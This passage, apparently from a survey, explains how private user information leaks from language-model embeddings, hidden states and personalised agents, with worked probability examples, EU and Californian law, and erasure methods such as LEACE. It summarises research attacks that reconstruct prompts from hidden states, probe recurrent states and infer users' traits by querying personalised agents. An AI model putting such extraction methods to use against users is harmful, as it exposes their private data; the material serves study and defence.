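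Someone who can identify the films a user has rated can also identify the user, because few people have rated the same combination. Suppose a service has a million users, and each of three films has been rated by 1% of them, independently of the other two. About 10,000 users have rated the first film, 100 have rated the first two, and one has rated all three. An outsider who knows three films a colleague has rated, perhaps from conversation, could then find the colleague's record and see everything else in it.

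Beková and Alves tested this on MovieLens, using a ratings table with embeddings in place of film names. They gave the outsider a few of a target's films and ratings, then ranked all users by how closely their ratings matched these. The target's average rank improved rapidly as the outsider knew more films. An incorrect film match has a limited effect because the ranking combines evidence from all the known films. Obscuring the descriptions made users substantially harder to find when the outsider had only titles, but re-identification remained effective when the outsider had descriptions.

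### Holding hidden states

A company that runs a whole chat model already receives the prompt, so it would gain nothing by reconstructing the prompt from hidden states. But some systems pass hidden states to a party that isn't supposed to see the text. In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. Outside safety auditors are another example, since they may inspect hidden states for signs of false or harmful answers (Dong, Meng and colleagues, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2025).

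These parties receive far more numbers than someone who steals stored embeddings. A 4,112-token prompt produces nearly 17 million numbers at one layer of Llama-3-8B, while OpenAI's encoder in the earlier test produced 1,536 for a whole text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that an attacker can also work through the prompt one position at a time, because each token has its own state.

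Dong and colleagues reconstructed a medical prompt of exactly that length from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. The token F1 score, which measures the overlap between two texts' tokens, was 86.88 out of 100, so roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing. None of their long reconstructions was exact, but many errors were near-synonyms.

That attack requires the model's weights, which a server in split inference may well have. An auditor who can only observe hidden states would have to train a separate model to translate them into text, using prompts similar to the users' own. Dong and colleagues reached an F1 score of 81.6 with this approach on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

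Deeper layers may not be safer, even though prompts are harder to reconstruct from them. On 479 short prompts to the 32-layer Llama-2, the best method at each depth reconstructed 53% exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16, and 4% from the last layer. This decline may come from the difficulty of the search rather than from lost information. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, cite a proof that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states in language models. If so, every layer still determines the prompt in principle, and a better search method could reconstruct more than 4% from the last layer.

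Fan and Wang also tested a simpler method in split inference. It let a server with the model's weights recover between 92% and nearly 100% of the tokens in patients' conversations with doctors, depending on which of ten models the server ran. Such a server doesn't need a probe, because it can recover the prompt and ask a language model about the user.

A linear probe is more useful to someone who sees only a fragment of what a model stores. Several recent models compress part of a conversation into a recurrent state, a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the conversation gets. A service may keep this block between requests. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ridge probes 8,192 very coarsely rounded numbers from a state of 5.5 million, or about 0.15%. The probes had to identify which of four private conditions an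 invented user had mentioned. They were right 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers chose the most informative numbers in advance, 32 were enough for 75% accuracy.

The researchers trained the probes on the histories of only 96 invented people and tested them on 32 others whose histories used different wording. An attacker who knows the model can therefore train a probe on labelled histories they write themselves, without any real user's data. The task is easier than most real ones because the histories follow templates and state the condition outright.

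Fu and colleagues found that the information could still be recovered after the conversation moved on to public topics. Deleting a sentence from the visible chat doesn't remove its effect on a recurrent state that the service continues to use. They also showed that an attacker with an ordinary account on a shared machine could infer an invented user's age from the graphics processor's total power consumption, without reading the state. They did this under controlled conditions, with repeated requests and careful calibration.

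### Seeing only the answers

Suppose an AI assistant arranges dinners and trips for a user and remembers what it has learned about her. The restaurants and travel agents it deals with can't read its memory, but they see what it chooses. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an outsider could infer about the user by making ordinary requests, without asking the assistant about her.

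One method examines choices that a request left to the assistant. If the assistant picks a vegetarian restaurant although nobody mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian, or the assistant may have picked the restaurant because it was good. The method then makes another request, such as one for catering, for which the two explanations predict different choices. It keeps a claim about the user only if the assistant's choices support it and none contradicts it.

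Bayes' rule explains why several weak clues add up. Say 10% of users are vegetarian, and the assistant makes a vegetarian choice for 90% of vegetarians and 20% of everyone else. After one vegetarian choice, the probability that the user is vegetarian is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

After the assistant makes two vegetarian choices, the probability that the user is vegetarian is 0.69, and after three it is 0.91, provided the choices are independent given the user's diet. If the assistant made vegetarian choices equally often for everybody, the probability would stay at 0.10 however many requests the outsider made.

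If a model encodes an attribute of a user but never uses it, only someone who can read the model's embeddings or hidden states can recover it. Once the attribute changes what the model does, anyone who sees enough of the model's choices can start to infer it. Encrypting the model's memory or replacing the user's words with a compressed summary doesn't prevent this, because the inference relies only on those choices.

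Li and colleagues tested their method and seven earlier ones on four sets of personalised tasks, with three memory systems and up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored each method's claims about users with F1, which here combines the share of claims that were correct with the share of true facts that the method found. The new method scored 0.619, while the two best earlier methods reached only 0.100. The gap is partly due to the choice of earlier methods, several of which are designed to extract stored text that is inaccessible in this setting. But the two best were designed to infer facts about people.

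Choosing each request based on the previous answers greatly improved the results. On a balanced subset of the tasks, the full method scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed list of about as many requests. About 37% of the full method's claims on this subset were still wrong, so an outsider who acted on a single claim would often be mistaken.

The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and at most three requests. The new method averaged 0.500, and the best competing method averaged 0.180. They tested only 20 users per service, and the margins of error overlapped for Google. They chose facts that they had confirmed each service remembered, so the scores don't measure how much of everything a user says would leak.

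Defences that screened each answer separately did poorly. After 16 follow-up requests, the outsider still recovered about 65% as much under one of them as with no defence, and about 90% as much under another. A third defence compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without knowing the user, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the average recovery score to 0.187, but the assistant also did worse at its tasks, scoring 0.48 on one set, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. The choices that reveal a user's preferences are often the ones that make personalisation worthwhile, and no setting of this defence stopped recovery completely while keeping the assistant as useful as before.

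### Finding out whether someone's data was in the training set

Knowing that a model was trained on a person's data can reveal something about them even if the model never repeats any of it. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on messages from patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's messages were included reveals their diagnosis. Most research on this problem, known as membership inference, assumes that the attacker has the exact text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues studied a more realistic case in which the attacker has only other texts by the same person.

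The attacker compares the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each of m texts with the probability from a reference model that didn't train on the person's data:

T = (1/m) Σ ln( p_model(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ) )

If the fine-tuned model assigns unusually high probability to a person's new emails, it was probably trained on that person's old ones. The reference model corrects for emails that any model would predict well, such as "Thanks, see you then." The attacker needs a threshold for T but no labels for age or any other attribute.

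Kandpal and colleagues proved a limit on this signal for an idealised case in which both models have learned their data perfectly. The long-run average of T is at most α × χ², where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. If two people's writing is equally distinctive, the limit is ten times as high for a person who wrote 1% of the data as for one who wrote 0.1%. A person who wrote very little, in a style like everyone else's, would be nearly impossible to detect.

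The experiments fit this account. The researchers fine-tuned models on Reddit comments, news articles and emails from the company Enron, and in some cases could detect almost perfectly whether a person's writing had been used. The attack did well on the Enron emails, about 91,000 messages from 136 senders. Adding a shared feature, similar to an email signature, to all of a person's texts could make detection up to 40% more effective.

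These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The attack also needs the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts. Many chat services return only the answer, so an outsider couldn't run the attack on them as described.

If a system learns a vector for each person, anyone who can see which account IDs have a vector knows whose data the model trained on, so an attacker may not need statistics.

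## Profiling, unequal treatment and the law

A probe that scores well on average can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a betting company runs a probe on the embeddings of 100,000 users to find the 2% who have a gambling problem. The probe flags 90% of the users with the problem (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Has the problem | Doesn't have it | Total |
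|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,600 flags are right, or about 16%. Writing the calculation in odds shows why:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 2/98 × 0.9/0.1 = 18/98

The flag multiplies the odds that a person has the problem by nine, so it is evidence. But people without the problem outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so the 10% of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of people with the problem who are correctly flagged.

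Common measures of a probe's quality don't reveal this. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this probe has an AUC of about 0.965, which would look excellent in a paper. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without the problem, 90% of the people it flagged would have the problem.

The company could flag only users with higher scores. Under the same assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users would catch about 59% of those with the problem. Of the users flagged, 55% would have the problem, but the probe would miss roughly 810 people instead of 200. The better threshold depends on what the company does after flagging someone. A wrong flag does little harm if the user sees a link to a helpline, but much more if the company closes their account.

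### Errors that fall on particular groups

A probe with high average accuracy can also work badly for a particular group. If it is 95% accurate for 90% of users and 60% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. The probe can be less accurate for the smaller group because that group supplied few training examples, or because its members express the trait differently. When the probe relies on stereotyped cues, the errors fall on people who are unusual for their group, such as men in mostly female occupations.

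Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. Let s be the sensitivity, f the share of unaffected people whom the probe wrongly flags, and p the share of a group that has the trait. The share of flags that are right is

s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

Suppose a probe flags 90% of people who have a trait (s = 0.9) and 10% of people who don't (f = 0.1). Its flags are right 50% of the time in a group where 10% have the trait, but only 8% of the time in a group where 1% do. To make flags equally reliable in both groups without lowering s, the company would have to cut f to about 0.9% in the second group, which would give the two groups different error rates. Unless the trait is equally common in both groups or the probe is perfect, someone has to choose between equally reliable flags and equal error rates.

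### How an inference can harm someone

A correct inference can reveal something a person chose to keep private. If a shared family computer starts showing adverts aimed at gay men, relatives may conclude that the son who uses it is gay. They may conclude the same if the inference was wrong, and he then has to deny it.

People may also get worse or narrower service. The career advice that changed with a user's favourite sport is one example. Others come from volunteers who tried a dashboard built by Chen and colleagues, which showed the chatbot's apparent inferences about them and let them change these. One man asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to "low", and got an 8-day trip. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Another woman asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking when it had identified her as a girl. The volunteers'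 anecdotes come from steered models, so they don't show how often ordinary users have the same experience.

Exclusion is harder to notice than bad advice. Someone whom a system has flagged as a credit risk may never see the cheaper loan offer, and so won't know to complain. An incorrect flag does as much damage here as a correct one, and the first example shows that most flags can be incorrect.

There is less evidence of manipulation with probes, though three of the dashboard's users worried that companies would use their demographic information for targeted advertising. A manipulator can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a medical test. If the betting company sent tempting offers to everyone it flagged, it would reach 90% of its problem gamblers while contacting under 12% of its users. For the company, the 9,800 false flags would mean only some wasted messages.

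All of this is worse if people can't see or correct the inference. Asking the chatbot what it has inferred is unreliable, since the models Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never named the group that the researchers' probes detected. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the memory settings in commercial chatbots don't solve the problem, because they control only explicitly stored memories. They also argue that false inferences are harmful because a model can repeat them as facts about a named person.

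### What inferences are good for

Some inferences help the person they are about. A tutor that recognises how a student works can give more relevant help, and the Pencil Code models predicted new students' programs better after being given only a few of each student's earlier programs. The study didn't include any tutoring, so it is not evidence that students learn more.

The argument for accessibility is similar, but there is less evidence for it. If a chatbot detected that a user was struggling with long answers, it could shorten them without making the user disclose dyslexia. Chen and colleagues report, as an example of bias, that one dashboard user found answers became much shorter after a change to the education or socioeconomic setting. A shorter answer can be helpful or condescending, depending on whether the user wanted it, and the chatbot could often ask.

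Inferences are also useful for finding discrimination. A company can't check whether its chatbot serves women and men equally well without some way of telling which users are women, and many services don't collect that information. An audit needs only group averages, so it can tolerate errors about individuals, but it will tend to underestimate the gap. Suppose women and men are equally numerous, the true gap in answer quality is D, and a probe mislabels a share e of each group at random. The measured gap is then

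(1 − 2e) D

When 10% of the probe's labels are wrong, a 10-point gap looks like 8 points. Gaps are understated much more when the trait is rare. In the gambling example, 15.5% of flagged users and 0.2% of unflagged users have a gambling problem, so comparing the two groups would show only about 15% of any difference in how the company treats people with and without the problem. An audit of a small minority needs either much better labels or a correction for the probe's errors.

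### How ChatGPT estimates its users' ages

Among the benefits, protecting minors has led to the largest deployment. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The signals listed in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) include the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that since August 2026 anyone the system estimates to be under 18 has automatically received a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits sensitive content and forbids romantic language.

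Neither OpenAI page gives the type of model or its error rates, so it is unclear whether the system uses embeddings, and its performance is not evidence about linear probes. But the system raises the same problem of applying an imperfect prediction to individuals.

OpenAI's policy is to default to the more protective version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident about someone's age. This policy catches more minors but also misclassifies more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the version for teenagers, who had to provide more personal details to get out. Adults can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company, Persona, which deletes the images within seven days. Users can see their age category in the settings and email OpenAI to object to the prediction. The simplest way to avoid the prediction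 is to provide proof of age, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once that user has verified it.

The only public error rate is for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean around 12 million minors misclassified. The 12% figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

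The share of flags that are correct also depends on the error rate for adults, which OpenAI has not published. If a system checks a million users, 10% of them minors, and catches 88% of the minors, it correctly flags 88,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 1% of adults, 9,000 adults end up in the version for teenagers and 91% of all flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 10% of adults, 90,000 end up there and about half of all flags are wrong.

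Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses children's media, tried to trigger the system by sending about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT never switched the accounts, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. One reply discussed how people develop "at 13", so the chatbot evidently used the stated age while the account remained classified as an adult's.

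The test has limits. The system uses long-term behaviour, so a week may be too short, and adult testers may not use an account at the hours when teenagers do. But a user who states their age is the easiest case, and missing such a user for a week is a serious failure for a system meant to protect children.

### Showing people the chatbot's inferences

Chen and colleagues designed their dashboard to make the model's inferences about users visible. Their 19 volunteers used three versions of the chatbot: an ordinary one, one that displayed the probes' current readings with a confidence percentage, and one that also let users change the readings. Pinning "male", for example, steered the model towards treating the user as male and regenerated its answer.

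On a seven-point scale, the volunteers' average rating was 6.1 for wanting to see the dashboard's readings and 6.0 for wanting its controls. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. Five were uncomfortable seeing a machine infer their demographics and seven raised privacy concerns, though one of them pointed out that without the dashboard, users wouldn't know what the chatbot had inferred. Another said that if the inferences existed anyway, she would rather see and adjust them.

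Nearly half of the volunteers used the controls to find biased answers. But removing all stereotypes might not have pleased everyone. The man who kept getting dress suggestions from the chatbot would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. One volunteer also thought a poor user might dislike having to correct a reading by selecting "low" for socioeconomic status.

Ten volunteers linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its readings. This is a risk as well as a benefit, because a chatbot that correctly guesses someone's age can still give them bad travel advice. The display and the controls used different probes, so a user who changed "male" to "female" was not simply editing the displayed number. The new answer may differ from what the chatbot would have given a woman. Most of the volunteers had a background in science or technology, so their ratings may not represent the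 public's.

### Asking a model about one's own name

The dashboard needs access to a model's hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) present a self-audit tool they built that doesn't need this access. They call it a "privacy probe", but it uses prompts instead of a classifier. It tests what a model associates with a person's name, not what it infers during a conversation.

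A user enters their full name and chooses three of 50 features, such as eye colour or employer. The tool prompts the model to complete sentences about that person, using up to five phrasings and many two-letter openings for the missing word. It combines the completions into a ranking of likely answers and a confidence score.

In the main study, 303 residents of 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o and judged its answers themselves. Its top answer was right 45% of the time. Staufer and Morehouse emphasise that it reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 features, but few people tested two of those 11. Eight participants tested the number of people the user has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of them, and only three tested awards received. Its accuracy was about 94% for gender and 83% for sexual orientation, but first names usually reveal gender, and guessing "heterosexual" would be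 right for most people.

The researchers argue that GPT-4o wasn't just guessing the most common answer, because it was often right about people with less common traits, such as blue eyes. However, one of the two-letter openings came from the user's true answer, so an opening such as "bl" could have helped the model produce "blue", although the tool mixed it with 20 random ones. The model did badly on features that are hard to guess, getting 4% of birth dates right, 7% of occupations, and none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers that people tested.

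Much of the accuracy seems to have come from names. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who didn't. As Staufer and colleagues point out, an answer alone can't show whether the model memorised a fact, inferred it from the name or guessed from the general population. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a model will output about someone than of what it has stored.

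Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, yet 72% of participants wanted language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The first figure may be low because people mostly tested harmless features. In an earlier survey of 155 EU residents, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern, but under 3% of people in the main study chose to test their phone number or medical condition. The two findings are also compatible, since someone may not mind a correct guess about their hair but still want some control over what a model outputs about them to others.

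### When a user vector is personal data

A legal right to that kind of control depends first on whether the information is personal data. Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Suppose the messaging service from earlier sections stores a vector of 768 numbers under a user's account ID. The vector is personal data when the service holds it, because the service can link it to her, even though nobody can interpret the numbers by eye. A prediction made from the vector, such as "probably under 25", is also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition covers opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts.

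The position is less certain if the service replaces her ID with a code and sends the vector to an analytics firm. The Court considered a similar arrangement in September 2025, in case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying the people. But the sender's duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the sender's own position when it collects the data.

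The service therefore still has to treat the user vector as personal data and tell the user about the firm. It remains open whether the firm holds personal data. A firm with the same encoder might be able to match the vector to her public posts, as the results on writing style suggest, but the judgment doesn't settle how accurate the match would have to be. The case also concerned written comments, and the Court didn't consider embeddings.

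A vector that a model learned in training raises a further problem because it may be part of the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions for everyone in the training data. The likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case and may consider attacks such as attribute inference and membership inference.

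A successful probe would therefore count against a claim that the model is anonymous, but one failed probe would prove little. The Opinion doesn't discuss user vectors, but it would be very hard to call a model anonymous if it keeps a separate vector for each account ID and the company can still link those IDs to people.

### Sensitive traits and profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or economic situation. Running an income probe on a user's vector clearly qualifies, while storing the vector to power a search box probably doesn't. It is less clear how the definition applies to a chatbot whose hidden states represent a user's gender when nobody set out to infer it. Profiling isn't illegal in itself, but the service needs a legal basis for it and has to be open about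 it.

The rules are much stricter for the traits listed in Article 9, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies may not process data revealing these traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age, gender and income are not on the list.

In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court extended this protection to indirect inferences. A Lithuanian law required certain officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to appear online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

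So if the service uses a probe to label the user as gay, Article 9 applies even if the label is wrong. It is unclear whether Article 9 also applies to the vector if no one has run a probe on it. On a broad reading of C-184/20, data is sensitive if someone could deduce a protected trait from it, which might cover almost any detailed record of a person's behaviour. But a reader of the Lithuanian declarations needed only a partner's name to deduce the trait, while someone with the vector would need a trained probe, and its guess might be wrong most of the time.

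### Seeing and contesting an inference

Article 15 of the GDPR gives the user a right to a copy of her personal data. The Board's guidelines on access include inferred data, so she can ask for stored predictions as well as her messages. The copy should in principle include the vector, but she couldn't interpret its 768 numbers. Although the GDPR requires companies to communicate intelligibly, it's unsettled whether the service would have to run probes to find out what can be inferred about her from the vector, since that would mean creating new sensitive inferences in order to disclose them.

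People have stronger rights if an inference about them leads to an important decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. If it is based on a contract or consent, they can demand human involvement and contest the result.

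Article 22 can apply to a company that supplies a score and leaves the decision to somebody else. In Case C-634/21 (2023), a lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same would apply if the messaging service computed a credit score from the user's vector and a bank relied heavily on it. In a 2025 judgment (C-203/22), the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a decision used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

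The effect of ordinary personalisation is harder to classify. A film recommendation is almost certainly too minor for Article 22. Stereotyped career advice might affect someone's life, but the user still makes the decision, and the influence of any one answer is hard to prove. It is also unclear whether a user can have a prediction corrected. If the service stores "female, 70%" for a man, the GDPR gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the company could argue that 70% was an accurate estimate given what it knew.

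### Proposed changes in the EU

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Under the Commission's version, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would make it easier for the analytics firm to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply when it holds the coded vectors or passes them on.

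National governments rejected that part in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they would keep the existing definition and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation instead. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded it would weaken employees' data rights. For now, the current definition and the Court's judgments apply.

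### Inferences under Californian law

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them itself, although the business need not reveal trade secrets. Since 2025, the Act has also specified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it.

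If the messaging service were covered by the Act, a stored prediction of the user's income would count as personal information. So would the vector, because the definition includes anything a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer. As in the EU, it is less clear whether the service would have to work out what the vector reveals. From January 2027, state regulations will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing or jobs, and often to let them opt out.

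The right to delete is narrower than the right to know. It covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business could argue that it computed her vector instead of collecting it. She might then be able to make the service delete her messages and disclose what it had inferred from them, but not make it delete the inference.

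## Removing user information from embeddings

Instead of deleting a user's vector or leaving it unchanged, a company can alter it so that probes can no longer recover a particular attribute, while trying to keep the vector useful for search or recommendations.

### Projecting out a probe's direction

A linear probe reads an embedding h only through w · h, so the simplest method deletes the part of h that lies along w, as in the earlier removal tests:

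h′ = P h, where P = I − wwᵀ / (w · w)

I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying out gives h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w. The made-up "under 25" probe from the first section had weights (1.5, 2.0, 0.5), so w · w = 6.5. For the first user, w · h = 0.8, so the projection subtracts about 0.12 times w and turns (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) into (0.62, −0.75, 1.14). The second user's embedding becomes (−0.05, −0.04, 0.32). The probe now gives both users the same 43% chance of being under 25. But their embeddings still differ, and a new probe might separate younger users from older ones in another way.

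This happens because a trained probe relies mostly on the least noisy evidence, so removing its direction leaves some of the other evidence in the embedding. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the average for users under 25 minus the average for older users is δ = (2, 2). Within each group the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (4, 1) because the first number is less noisy. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, this probe is 87% accurate. Projecting out its direction leaves a difference of about (−0.35, 1.41) between the group averages, so a second probe can still reach 65%.

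Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than guessing. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran 35 rounds on embeddings of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Repeated projections can also remove a lot of other information, and in the two-number example a second round would remove everything that was left.

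### The condition behind LEACE

Removing δ, the difference between the group averages, is more efficient than removing w. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one projection along this difference protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

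Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the general rule. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every number in the embedding has zero covariance with the property. For a yes-or-no property Z,

Cov(hᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (average of hᵢ when Z = 1 − overall average of hᵢ)

so zero covariance means that both groups have the same average embedding. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output on that group's average embedding, so its average output must then be the same for both groups. The losses used to train linear probes are convex, which means that varying the output around its average can't lower the expected loss. The probe would therefore do at least as well if it gave everybody the same output. If the group averages differ, a small weight in the direction of the difference is enough to do better than a constant guess.

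Many transformations satisfy this condition. LEACE is the linear one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average and w is the direction of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus measures the attribute along w but subtracts along δ. In the earlier example, w · δ = 10, and the average user under 25 is at μ + δ/2. The bracket equals 5/10, so LEACE subtracts δ/2 and moves this average to μ. It moves the older group's average to μ as well, and one of the two dimensions survives.

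Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In a separate test on parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. LEACE also works for quantities, such as the share of a student's edits that undo progress, but its guarantee then covers only regressions that minimise squared error.

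### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two users under 25 have embeddings (3, 2) and (3, −2), and two older users have (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The first number might measure slang, and the second might measure message length relative to the average. LEACE sets the first number to 2 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. Both groups now average (2, 0), and logistic regression gives every user a 50% chance of being under 25. But the square of the second number is 4 for both younger users and 0.25 for both older ones, so a nonlinear classifier can classify all four correctly.

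Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. The rule "under 25 if the second number is above 1" is right for three of the four users. The LEACE guarantee covers the loss that probes minimise in training, not their accuracy. Ordinary training therefore wouldn't find this rule, but a deliberate search could.

The same gap appears in real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to face-image embeddings from four encoders. A linear probe then had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theory requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new people. A neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

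He and colleagues also proved that erasure can conflict with the task the embedding is used for. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and the rest are engineers. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, whatever their gender, will average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure must make these two averages equal. If it also keeps the one-point gap between nurses and engineers, it must raise men's scores by 0.6 relative to those of women in the same job. Anyone who knows a person's job can then use that difference to guess their gender.

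In a test by He and colleagues on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87, while a linear probe's AUC for the collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Their own variant, which removes the attribute separately within each diagnosis, kept the AUC for the collapsed lung at 0.87 but hid the tube no better than LEACE did.

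### From adversarial training to nonlinear erasure

Adversarial training was an early attempt to defeat nonlinear classifiers. While an encoder learns its main task, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a private attribute from the encoder's output. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. Each encoder learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new network with the same design as the adversary.

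| Main task and private attribute | New network, encoder trained normally | New network, encoder trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed less than a fifth of the above-chance accuracy for gender, even though the adversary appeared unable to predict gender. An encoder only has to prevent its current adversary from predicting the attribute, and it keeps changing while that adversary learns. A network trained afterwards can recover more because the encoder is then fixed.

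Later methods improved on this but still left information behind. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several on biographies and tweets. With the best earlier method, nonlinear classifiers still scored 8 to 14 points above guessing. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the classifiers they tested close to guessing. It gradually reduces HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. How much erasure worsened other predictions depended on the language model. For one larger model, predictions of profession got only slightly worse, provided Obliviator could use profession labels during erasure.

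In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost further. Their encoder turns an embedding x into an erased version z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the person's attribute c. Training minimises

‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

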